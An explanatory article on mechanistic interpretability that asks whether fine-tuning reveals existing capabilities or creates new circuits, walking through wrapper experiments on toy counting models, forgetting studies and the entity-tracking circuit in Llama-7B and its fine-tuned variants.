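# Does fine-tuning reuse a model's existing circuits or build new ones?

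## Revealing and conferring a capability, and what a circuit is

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, a long period of training to predict the next piece of text. The result is called the base model. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, or with a reward, so that it follows instructions or gets better at mathematics. Fine-tuned models often do things their base models did not. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find out whether fine-tuning builds the mechanisms behind this new performance or only brings into use mechanisms that pretraining had already built.

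Suppose a shop wants a base model to fill in delivery days on order notes. Given the text "Ordered Tuesday, next-day delivery, arrives on", the model nearly always continues with a price, a street name or the wrong weekday. An engineer fine-tunes it for a few minutes on two hundred notes with the correct day filled in, and it then names the right day for 90% of new notes. Could the base model already work out the next day?

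If it could, fine-tuning revealed a capability, and if not, fine-tuning conferred one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call roughly the same pair elicitation and creation, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call it eliciting and teaching. Test scores do not show which has happened. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent capability and an absent one can start from the same score, and training improves both. The difference matters in practice because people with little data and money may be able to bring out a dangerous capability that is already there, while teaching a model a new one takes more resources. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting which capabilities prompting or fine-tuning can elicit as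 an unsolved problem.

### The trivialization objection

It is tempting to reply that the shop's model must have had the ability, since so little training brought it out. But how little is little? Without an answer, the reply leads somewhere absurd:

1. A model has a capability if there is some way of getting it to succeed reliably.
2. Fine-tuning is a way of getting a model to succeed reliably.
3. With enough data and compute, fine-tuning can get nearly any model to succeed at nearly any task that models can do at all.
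4. So nearly every model has nearly every capability.

This is the trivialization objection. The conclusion covers even a network with random weights, since enough training would make it capable, but nobody wants to say that the random weights could already write sonnets. The size of a network limits the third premise somewhat, but not enough to help much.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest that practitioners work with something close to the opening premise: a model is able to do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions, including the prompt and the sampling procedure. Such a generous definition makes sense because a model that fails under a clumsy prompt may still be competent, just as someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery does not lose the skill in a badly lit room.

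Harding and Sharadin themselves would reject the argument's second premise. They identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so fine-tuning produces a different model, and any success after tuning is the new model's. They concede in a note, however, that tuning differs from training only in degree, and that success after tuning with very little compute is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. We therefore still have to decide how little compute is little enough for success to count as such evidence.

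*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a capability as latent if prompting or steering can elicit it and as absent if the model needs explicit training. (Steering means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights.) The test for a latent capability therefore doesn't involve fine-tuning, but the result depends on how hard somebody searched for the right prompt or direction.

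The difficulty remains even when no training is involved. A language model gives some probability, however small, to almost every string of text, so almost every correct answer is a possible output. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks each word fragment uniformly at random. It could produce any text by luck, but it has almost no abilities. Li and Liu conclude that it is too weak a test to ask only whether an output is possible. They replace it with "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and optimization. This is sensible, but someone still has to choose the budgets.

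### Cutoffs, and a look inside

One can answer the objection by accepting this and saying that fine-tuning reveals a capability only if the amount of fine-tuning stays below a numerical cutoff.

The budget could be a limit on fine-tuning data. One definition in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) requires the fine-tuning dataset to be much smaller than the pretraining dataset. A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation*, explains the reasoning behind such a limit by assuming a training set "wildly insufficient to pick out the target behavior on its own". If two hundred order notes could never teach a randomly initialized network to read them, then whatever else the model needed must have come from pretraining. That may be the next-day calculation itself, or only a command of English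 and an ability to learn quickly.

Compute is another candidate. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) plots fine-tuned models, including one tuned on a mathematics dataset. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute for each model, so a cutoff at 10% would class all of them as cases of revealing a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures the smallest number of parameters that training must change to reach a given performance.

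Donoway and colleagues count bits. Their measure, excess description length, adds up how badly the model predicts each training label just before it trains on that label, and then subtracts what the finished model would still get wrong on the same number of fresh examples:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i under the parameters reached so far, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the average loss of the final model on held-out data. Suppose the shop's model starts out knowing only that the answer is one of seven weekdays, a loss of log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, per label, and ends at 0.1 bits. If the loss drops after 10 notes, the model has absorbed about 27 bits. If it drops after 60, the model has absorbed about 162. The smaller figure is consistent with a capability that the model already had and fine-tuning only revealed. However, the measure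 concerns prediction, and Donoway and colleagues state that it does not measure information at the level of the model's representations. Two models could therefore absorb the same 27 bits but change in quite different places.

The other answer to the objection is to examine the model's internals. However much training it took, fine-tuning revealed the capability if the machinery that produces "Wednesday" was already in the base model, and conferred it if that machinery is new. A usable criterion would have to specify which machinery must already be present, and that requires some account of what the machinery is.

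### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. Each position in the text keeps its own running vector from the first layer to the last. This running vector is the residual stream, and Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it in the usual way, as a communication channel that all the model's components share. Each component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in:

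final vector = token embedding + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLP blocks added

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for each earlier position and brings over a transformed version of what their streams contain. An MLP block works on one position at a time, passing the vector through simple units called neurons. It can compute things a head cannot easily, such as a mapping from one item to another. A layer holds several heads and one MLP block. The models that Li and Subramani study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks.

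Since components add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, what a head writes in layer 3 can still reach a block in layer 20. The model therefore forms a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another. A circuit is a small set of these components and the connections between them that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour.

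Suppose the fine-tuned shop model has a simple circuit. A head in layer 10, the carrier head, brings the weekday from the word "Tuesday" to the last position. An MLP block in layer 14, the next-day block, reads the weekday there and adds the following weekday to the stream. How would a researcher discover this circuit?

### Patching, ablation, probing and faithfulness

Activation patching needs a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. Here the clean note has "Tuesday" and the corrupted note has "Friday". The researcher runs both and stores every component's output. Then she runs the Tuesday note again, but swaps in the carrier head's output from the Friday run and lets the later layers compute from it. Her score is the logit of "Wednesday" minus the logit of "Saturday". Say this is +4 on the clean note and −4 on the corrupted one. If the patch brings it to −3, that single head accounts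 for seven eighths of the difference. If patching another head leaves the score at +3.9, that head has almost no effect on which day the model names. A finer version patches a single connection, so that only the next-day block receives the swapped output.

Each patch takes a separate run of the model, so researchers working with large models often estimate a patch's effect instead. They multiply the change in a component's output by the gradient of the score, which lets them rate all components at once. Li and Subramani describe two such methods. The ratings are approximations, so a circuit found this way needs checking.

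Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher sets the component's output to zero or to its average over many notes. Averaging keeps what the output has in common across notes and removes the part specific to Tuesday. If the model can no longer name the day without the carrier head, the head was necessary. Removing any component will probably do some damage, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of components of the same number and type.

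Faithfulness is measured with the reverse test, in which the researcher ablates everything except the proposed circuit and measures what fraction of the model's performance survives. If the full model gets 90% of the notes right and the carrier head and next-day block alone get 81%, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. This score means little without the circuit's size, because the whole model, treated as a circuit, scores 1.

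A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. A researcher trains it to read off a fact, such as the day of the order. If the probe works on new notes, the stream contains that fact in an accessible form. Finding out whether the model uses the fact requires an intervention.

Jain and colleagues define a capability using a readout of this kind. They split an input into the data to process (here "Tuesday") and the part that identifies which capability to apply (roughly, the rest of the note). A model has the capability if, for every input in the relevant domain, a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, regardless of the model's output. The domain matters because, for example, an 8-bit adder circuit can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits. Under this definition, a model can have a capability that never shows in its output, which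 fine-tuning could then reveal. The definition is also rather generous, because where the stream represents "Tuesday" clearly, a linear readout can relabel Tuesday as Wednesday by itself. A model that merely remembers the order day would therefore seem to qualify as able to work out the next one.

### Ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make example outputs more probable. It minimizes the average of −log p(y|x), where y is the example output and x the prompt. The formula is the same no matter who wrote the examples. When another model, usually a stronger one, wrote them, the procedure is called distillation. The examples may then contain solutions that the base model would rarely or never have produced.

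Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one than it was in the model before tuning.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Many versions also charge a penalty for drifting away from the base model. With R for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, the best achievable distribution over answers is, as Li and Liu set out,

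q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where p₀ is the base model. Say the base model gives the right answer once in a thousand tries, and right answers earn one point more than wrong ones. With β at 1, the right answer's share rises only to about 0.3%. With β at 0.1 it rises to about 96%. An answer with probability zero would stay at zero. So RL can produce a spectacular gain simply by reweighting what the base model already did now and then, and SFT on a stronger model's solutions can bring in something the base model never did. Li and Liu argue for this reason that the name of the method does not tell revealing from conferring.

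LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, restricts which numbers may change and can be combined with any of these methods. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an addition of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

### What may have changed inside

The shop's engineer could have used any of these methods and seen the same jump in accuracy. Several different changes could lie behind it.

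Fine-tuning may have added a small transformation on top of an existing computation. The base model might have already worked out the delivery day as a number, and the transformation turns that number into a name. Or the base model might have tracked only the order day, and the transformation shifts it by one day. Both transformations could be tiny, but the second is the step the shop was asking about.

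The circuit may have been complete in the base model but too weak to determine the output. In that case, the carrier head and the next-day block already worked, but other components had a larger effect and led the model to output a price or a street name, and fine-tuning would have strengthened the circuit.

Or both components existed, but the connection between them was wrong. The next-day block took its input from a head that attended to another part of the note, and fine-tuning switched that input to the correct head.

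Fine-tuning may instead have changed what activates the circuit. The base model might use the circuit to complete "Today is Tuesday, so tomorrow is" correctly, but not when it reads an order note. After fine-tuning, order notes would activate it too.

Finally, the parts may be new. In that case, nothing in the base model mapped one weekday to the next, and training built a head, a feature (a direction in the activations that represents a concept) or a set of stored facts to do this.

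A real model may well show several of these at once, and telling them apart is harder than the toy case suggests. Patching and ablation measure effects on a behaviour, but the base model has hardly any correct behaviour on order notes to measure. Researchers instead trace the circuit in the fine-tuned model and look for the same parts in the base model, or they find a related task at which the base model already succeeds.

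## A small transformation added on top of an existing capability

Jain and colleagues got around this difficulty by making base models whose abilities they knew in advance. They either wrote a program into a transformer's weights or trained a tiny transformer on an artificial language, then fine-tuned the model and looked for the old computation in it. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely removes the old computation and typically adds a small, localized transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of it.

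Let f be a capability in their sense, one that a linear readout can recover at some layer. Fine-tuning may turn f into g∘f, so that the model computes f(x) for an input x as before and then applies a transformation g to the result. The old capability is relevant to the new task if g∘f gives the right answer on every example in a comparatively small fine-tuning dataset. It is strongly relevant if g∘f also works on every other input the new task might include, and weakly relevant if it does not.

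Suppose the new task is to continue a film review in the same tone. Recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant to this task. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because a reviewer who calls a film "not bad" is using negative words to praise it. Jain and colleagues found wrappers mostly over weakly relevant capabilities. In those cases, they could often identify specific neurons or layers in the later half of the model that seemed to carry out the transformation g.

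### Counting a's and counting b's

In the main experiment, the base model can count how often the letter a occurs in a string, and fine-tuning is supposed to teach it to count b's. However, every fine-tuning string contains exactly one more b than a, so the model can answer correctly without looking at the b's. If a string has four a's, the old capability gives 4, and a small added transformation, the wrapper, adds 1 to get the correct answer, 5.

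Asked to count the b's in a string with four a's and nine b's, a model that has learned only to add one to the number of a's will answer 5. Jain and colleagues therefore tested each fine-tuned model both on strings with exactly one more b than a and on strings without that difference. One of their models had rarely had to count b's in pretraining. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on strings that always had one more b than a, at a tenth of the average pretraining learning rate, it counted b's correctly in 100% of the strings with that difference and 0% of those without it. Random guessing would score above 0%, but the add-one rule would score exactly 0% because it gives the wrong answer for every string without the difference.

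After fine-tuning, the model still used its old capability and added one to the result. A developer who tested only on strings like those in the fine-tuning data would think the model could now count b's, and might ask whether fine-tuning had revealed this capability or created it, when it had done neither.

### How they built the models

Some of the models came from Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiled counting model has three blocks with one attention head each. The researchers know what the model's attention should look like because they wrote the program, but its original weights did not come from training.

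They therefore also trained a model of about three million parameters on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols at random into longer strings. A prefix specified the task for each string, such as counting the a's in it. They varied how often the task was about b. When 0.1% of tasks were about b, the base model got 27% of its b counts right after 200,000 steps of pretraining. When 10% or 30% were, it got 99.9% right, so it could already do the task that fine-tuning would later train.

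The fine-tuning experiments mainly used learning rates one-tenth and one-hundredth of the average pretraining rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and developers commonly fine-tune at much lower rates than they use for pretraining.

### Looking for the old computation

In one test, Jain and colleagues pruned neurons based on their effect on the old task, counting a's. They multiplied the gradient of the old task's loss by the weights, which estimates how much the loss would fall if a weight were zero, and removed the neurons with the largest products. At the lower learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, while accuracy on the new task fell. In the compiled model, removing a single weight could raise accuracy on the old task by over 60%. The pruned model still gave many different counts, so it was not just repeating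 a common answer.

We should be careful with this test because it selects neurons based on how much removing them improves the old task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, ran a similar search on three instruction-tuned models with about three billion parameters each. For each task, they looked for up to three attention heads whose removal improved performance, then tested the effect on examples they had not used in the search. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where one model improved from 70.4% to 83.5%.

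Nguyen and colleagues did not compare those heads with the base models, so their results don't establish that the heads are wrappers. They also proved, for a simplified attention model, that ordinary training on two conflicting tasks at once can produce a head that helps one task and harms the other. A small removable part that holds a skill back may therefore not have been added by fine-tuning. The evidence for a wrapper is stronger in the counting experiment, because the researchers knew that the base model could count a's. In the compiled model, removing a weight brought the skill back only if the model had been fine-tuned on strings with the planted correlation.

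Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes on the output of each block to predict the number of a's. They used strings in which the number of a's was not always one less than the number of b's, so that a probe could not succeed just by finding the number of b's and subtracting one. In most settings the probes could still recover the number of a's, with much the same pattern across the layers as in the base model.

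The compiled model's attention pattern showed that the head that found the a's still attended to them after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. The same was true at a higher rate when the fine-tuning strings kept the correlation. When they didn't, the head began to attend to b's as well as a's.

In their last test, reverse fine-tuning, they trained the fine-tuned model on the old task again. If the skill comes back faster than a comparable model can learn it for the first time, some of what supported it has probably survived. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model that had learned to count b's from scratch to count a's. That model needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of the two learning rates. The models that had once counted a's regained the skill in 100 to 1,000 steps if questions about b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if they had been rare.

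The wrapper showed up most clearly in the rare case, and 3,000 steps against 4,500 is not an overwhelming margin. The recovery also worked at the lower rate, which strengthens the evidence. The skill returned about as quickly even when the researchers had deliberately fine-tuned the model to answer questions about a's wrongly.

### Removing plot twists

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. They pretrained a 91-million-parameter model on stories with instructions attached, such as to include a twist. They then fine-tuned it to stop writing twists, and finally tried to reverse this by fine-tuning it on stories that all had one. A control model was pretrained only on stories without twists and learned to write them only at this last stage. The researchers used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to check whether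 each generated story contained a twist.

The researchers tried to remove the twists in three ways. The simplest, which they call filtering, was to fine-tune on stories without twists. Afterward, 44% of the model's stories in one run and 69% in another still had a twist, so a high share early in reverse fine-tuning might only reflect behavior that filtering had not removed. The second method combined filtering with relabelling stories that had foreshadowing as stories with a twist, and left twists in 31% and 50% of stories. The third, filtering plus randomization, trained the model to ignore requests for a twist by adding them to stories that had none. This reduced the share to 12%, the same as for the control.

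| Share of stories with a twist | Before reverse fine-tuning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering plus randomization, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering plus randomization, presumably the lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control that never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because the models' outputs initially don't show which one learned about twists in pretraining. Any head start must therefore come from something inside the model. There does seem to be one, but it disappears by 3,000 steps.

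These percentages are weak evidence, though. All but one of those Jain and colleagues report for this experiment are rounded multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 16 stories. If so, 56% versus 31% is nine stories versus five. The judge was also wrong about 8% of the time, so many of the "twists" at the start may have been its mistakes. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the models that had once written twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

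Fine-tuning evidently did not remove everything the model learned from pretraining on twists. We cannot tell from relearning speed whether what remained was the whole mechanism for writing a twist or only knowledge that makes the mechanism quick to rebuild.

### When the computation did change

The wrapper appeared under fairly specific conditions. The next table gives the accuracy at counting b's, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, of the model that had rarely counted b's in pretraining and started at 27%. The test strings break the one-letter difference, so the add-one rule doesn't work on them, and a high score means that the model has learned to count b's.

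| Fine-tuning strings that keep the difference | Average pretraining rate | 10 times lower | 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% | 51.8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 8.9% |
| All | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

When every string kept the difference, the model relied on the shortcut at all three rates. When only one string in five was an exception, the model learned to count b's fairly well at the middle rate. With no correlation, it learned the task almost perfectly at that rate, but its accuracy on the old task fell from 100% to 10%. The probes also became less accurate at reading the number of a's at this rate when questions about b had been rare in pretraining. That was the only setting in which Jain and colleagues saw probe accuracy drop.

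This makes the wrapper less convincing as a general account of fine-tuning. In the counting experiment, the old computation changed most in the runs where the model learned a new skill, and the evidence for a wrapper is strongest where it learned only a trick. The model could fall back on the trick even when it already had the skill. One base model, with 30% of its counting questions about b, could already count b's correctly 99.9% of the time. After fine-tuning at the middle rate on strings that always kept the difference, its accuracy was only about 20% on strings that broke it. When a fifth of the fine-tuning strings broke the difference, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

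In another experiment, Jain and colleagues compiled a model that sorts the letters of a string and returns the fifth largest, then fine-tuned it to return the letter at a different rank. When no shortcut was available, fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate they tried left the sorting step intact and changed only which position the model read. The fine-tuned model was right 91% of the time. At a rate ten times higher, fine-tuning damaged the sorting step and accuracy was only 28.5%. The small change at the lowest rate did produce a new ability, and that ability depended on a substantial existing mechanism, the sorting step. At the highest rate, the model reached 99.3% accuracy even though the sorting pattern was distorted, so it had presumably found another method.

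After fine-tuning at the highest learning rate, the compiled counting model also failed to recover its ability to count a's under reverse fine-tuning. The model trained on the grammar did recover, even after fine-tuning at the average pretraining learning rate. This difference is a reason for caution in generalizing from compiled models to trained ones.

### What toy models and probes can show

Toy models are useful here because the researcher knows what the base model can do and which shortcut is available. In a real language model we would have to guess at both. Jain and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning can produce a wrapper, and readily does so when a trivial adjustment to an old answer fits all the data. But because they created the shortcut themselves, their results cannot show how often real fine-tuning data allow such an adjustment. Programming problems, for example, are unlikely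 to.

Their definition of a capability also biases the result, because under it a model keeps its ability to count a's even when no later component uses the count. Capabilities defined this way will be hard to destroy, so it is unsurprising that fine-tuning rarely destroys them. Pruning and reverse fine-tuning therefore matter because they show that the model can still act on the old count. The definition also puts no limit on how much of the computation g may perform.

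### Tests in larger models

The wrapper claim is that the old capability survives fine-tuning and that the new performance consists of that capability plus a small transformation. Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 addresses whether the old capability survives.

*Spurious forgetting* is a drop in performance without a loss of the underlying knowledge. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Brief retraining during those steps restored accuracy to nearly 100%, and brief retraining at the end of the new training restored it to 96%.

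Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that the underlying capability survives only temporarily. They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings from the same grammar with some of its rules left out. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but when those rules appeared in the input, they still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. This ability broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

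The two kinds of loss depend differently on the learning rate η. With the optimizer Adam, each step changes a weight by roughly η. If the steps all push in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the directions are random, it moves only about η√t. To travel a distance d therefore takes

d/η steps under a steady push, and (d/η)² steps under random noise.

Luo and colleagues trained at three learning rates and found that the output changed according to the first formula and the representations decayed according to the second. At a tenth of the learning rate, the model therefore takes ten times as long to change its behaviour and a hundred times as long to lose the old representations. This may be why Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned for 10,000 steps at every rate, found that low rates best preserved the old skill.

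However, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning at a high learning rate can preserve earlier capabilities if training also keeps the model close to its old behaviour on pretraining data. The model can generate most of this data itself. Most of the experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer.

In a natural-language experiment, Luo and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after step 100. Until then, it could recover its French immediately when French text returned to the training data. Afterwards, much of this advantage was gone. The largest models they tested were the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models. When these were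 fine-tuned on particular formatting conventions, a similar separation between behavior and representations appeared only in limited cases.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe more exactly what can hide an old capability. They taught a transformer facts about two groups of fictional people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group's facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

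To explain the collapse, they use a simplified memory in which each fact has a key, a vector that stands for the person the fact is about:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

Here μ is a part that all keys share, e is a part specific to one fact, and α sets the strength of the shared part. Early in fine-tuning, the hidden state h of any old fact moves approximately as

dh/dt = −α · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient over the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is. All the old facts therefore shift together towards the new answers, and the model gives the wrong output although the differences between the old facts remain. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the normalization in the network makes training reverse the shift, and the old facts become readable again.

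Palit and colleagues then tested this on transformers. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in a model trained on the biographies. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. The shift is much like a wrapper, since it is a simple, removable transformation on top of intact knowledge. As in the counting experiment, it depended on a regularity in the fine-tuning data. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, the old facts faded gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. The shift explains only the loss of the old facts, because the model learned the new ones through separate changes specific to each fact.

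There is less evidence on whether new performance in large models comes from a small transformation of an old capability. *TuCo* (2025), which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses of large models, describes the wrapper study as a bespoke analysis of synthetic tasks. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes a common view that SFT mainly brings out what pretraining taught. About a thousand examples can be enough to make a model behave as a helpful assistant, and one line of work places the features that drive instruction-following in the final layers. We would expect to find a wrapper there, but the final layers might be computing part of the answer rather than adjusting one that the base model had already computed.

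## The same entity-tracking circuit before and after fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues had to build base models whose abilities they knew, but Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary one, Llama-7B, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They chose entity tracking, a task the model already did fairly well. They traced the circuit for this task in the base model, then ran the same circuit inside three fine-tuned versions. They concluded that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism without fundamentally altering it, though I think their numbers support about half of that conclusion.

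### Seven boxes

The task tests entity tracking, which means keeping account of what a text has said about each of several things. A prompt lists seven boxes, each with a random letter and one object, and then begins a sentence about one of them:

"The lamp is in Box Q, the apple is in Box F, the coin is in Box X, ... Box F contains the"

The next word should be "apple". The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so the model cannot succeed by finding the same phrase earlier in the text and copying the word that followed it. Guessing randomly among the seven objects would be correct 14% of the time.

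Llama-7B answers 66% of the entity-tracking questions about boxes correctly. Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, gets 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which were fine-tuned only on synthetic arithmetic, both reach 82%. They used the same data, but Goat was trained with LoRA and FLoat without it. Since that data didn't mention boxes, whatever the models needed to know about them must have come from pretraining. The 16-point gain is therefore a promising case for testing whether fine-tuning reuses existing circuits.

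### Tracing the circuit

Prakash and colleagues used path patching, the finer kind of activation patching that changes a single connection. They paired each of 300 prompts with a scrambled one that had different objects, boxes and question. They ran the original prompt, swapped in the scrambled version of one head's contribution along one path, and scored the effect:

score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

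Here p is the probability of the correct object. If a patch lowers the probability of "apple" from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. The paths with the most negative scores matter most.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards, first finding the heads that directly affect the prediction, then the heads that feed those. An earlier head can influence a later one by changing its query, the vector that determines where the later head attends, or by changing the content that the later head picks up once it attends there. They found four groups. On the prompt above, the computation runs roughly like this:

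1. At the first "F", the structure readers gather information from their own part of the list, "the apple is in Box F".
2. At the second "F", in the final sentence, the position detectors attend back to the first one and pick up where in the list it stands, which is second.
3. At the last word, "the", the position transmitters collect this information from the second "F".
4. Also at the last word, the value fetchers use the position to attend to "apple", and they copy it into the prediction.

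The earlier heads pass the object's position, not the object, through the box labels. The value fetcher heads then use that position to retrieve the object.

Path patching produces a ranking with no natural stopping point, so the researchers had to choose how many heads to admit. They took 90, then pruned. With so many value fetchers, removing any single one would do little harm, because the others would cover for it. They therefore removed each head v together with a set K of other heads from its group, and calculated how much v contributed when those others were missing:

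contribution = [F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))] / F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))

F is accuracy, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without K. If the circuit scores 0.50 without K and 0.49 without both K and head v, then v contributes about 2% and stays. The researchers removed heads that contributed less than 1%. This left 5 structure readers, 20 position detectors, 7 position transmitters and 40 value fetchers, for a total of 72. A few heads appear in more than one group because they act at more than one place in the text, so the circuit contains 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024. It also contains every MLP block, because the researchers were studying how information moves between words and did not remove any blocks.

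### Telling position from object and label

Prakash and colleagues used pairs of prompts to show that the middle groups carry a position rather than the word "apple" or the letter F. Each possibility predicts a different answer on these prompts.

A shortened first prompt puts the lamp in Box Q, the apple in Box F and the coin in Box X, and ends with a question about Box Q. The correct answer is "lamp". A second prompt lists a drum in Box A, a fork in Box B and a shoe in Box C. The researcher runs the second prompt, copies the output of some heads into the run on the first prompt, and checks the model's new answer.

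| What the heads might carry | Box that the second prompt asks about | Answer to the first prompt after patching |
|---|---|---|
| The object | B | fork |
| The box label | F | apple |
| The position | C | coin |

Only position explains the answer "coin." Neither prompt asks about the box that holds the coin, but the coin is third in its list, just as the shoe is third in the other list.

There are far too many subsets of heads to try them all, so desiderata-based component masking learns which heads to patch. It gives each head an adjustable switch between patched and unpatched. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches to raise the logit of the predicted answer ("coin", when testing for position), with a small penalty for each patched head. This yields a small set of heads that jointly carry the information, which patching one head at a time could miss.

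In Llama-7B, all 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried position. The structure readers did not respond clearly to any of the tests, and the researchers named them after what they attend to. They then patched the same heads in the three fine-tuned models and found the same division of labour. The value fetchers had become better at retrieving the right object, by about 20% in Goat.

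### How much of the gain the old circuit explains

Prakash and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models still use the base model's circuit by measuring the circuit's faithfulness in all four models, ablating only attention heads.

| Model | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Random heads, same number | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
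| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The random circuits are an easy baseline to beat. They score well below the 14% expected from guessing, so the model must have rarely named any of the listed objects once so many of the heads it needed were ablated. Still, the 72 heads clearly account for most of the performance in all four models, even though the circuit was not adjusted to fit the fine-tuned ones.

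A faithfulness of 0.89 sounds as though the old circuit explains nearly everything about Goat. But most of Goat's accuracy is accuracy that Llama already had. If fine-tuning had not improved the 72 heads in the slightest, and they still scored 0.66, their faithfulness in Goat would be 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. What we want to know is how much of the improvement happened inside the old circuit:

share of gain = (circuit in tuned model − circuit in base model) / (full tuned model − full base model)

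For Goat this is (0.73 − 0.66) / (0.82 − 0.66), or 0.07/0.16, about 44%. For FLoat it is 0.06/0.16, about 38%. More than half of the gain depends on heads that were not in the circuit. (For Vicuna the calculation is meaningless, because there was hardly any gain to divide.)

These shares are rough. Each accuracy comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two points, so the true share for Goat could easily be a quarter or two thirds. The old circuit's share may also overstate what its heads contribute, because all of Goat's MLP blocks were running during the test and fine-tuning may have changed what those blocks supply to the heads.

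### More heads doing the same job

The researchers also traced the circuits of Goat and FLoat from scratch. Each has 175 heads, in the same four groups with the same roles, and recovers nearly all of its model's accuracy. Prakash and colleagues describe these larger circuits as approximately supersets of the original circuit. That description is a little loose, because each contains only 54 of the original 72 heads. Most of the missing heads are value fetchers, of which 27 of 40 remain.

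So fine-tuning seems to have added about 120 heads to the circuit. Did it build something, then, or only turn something up?

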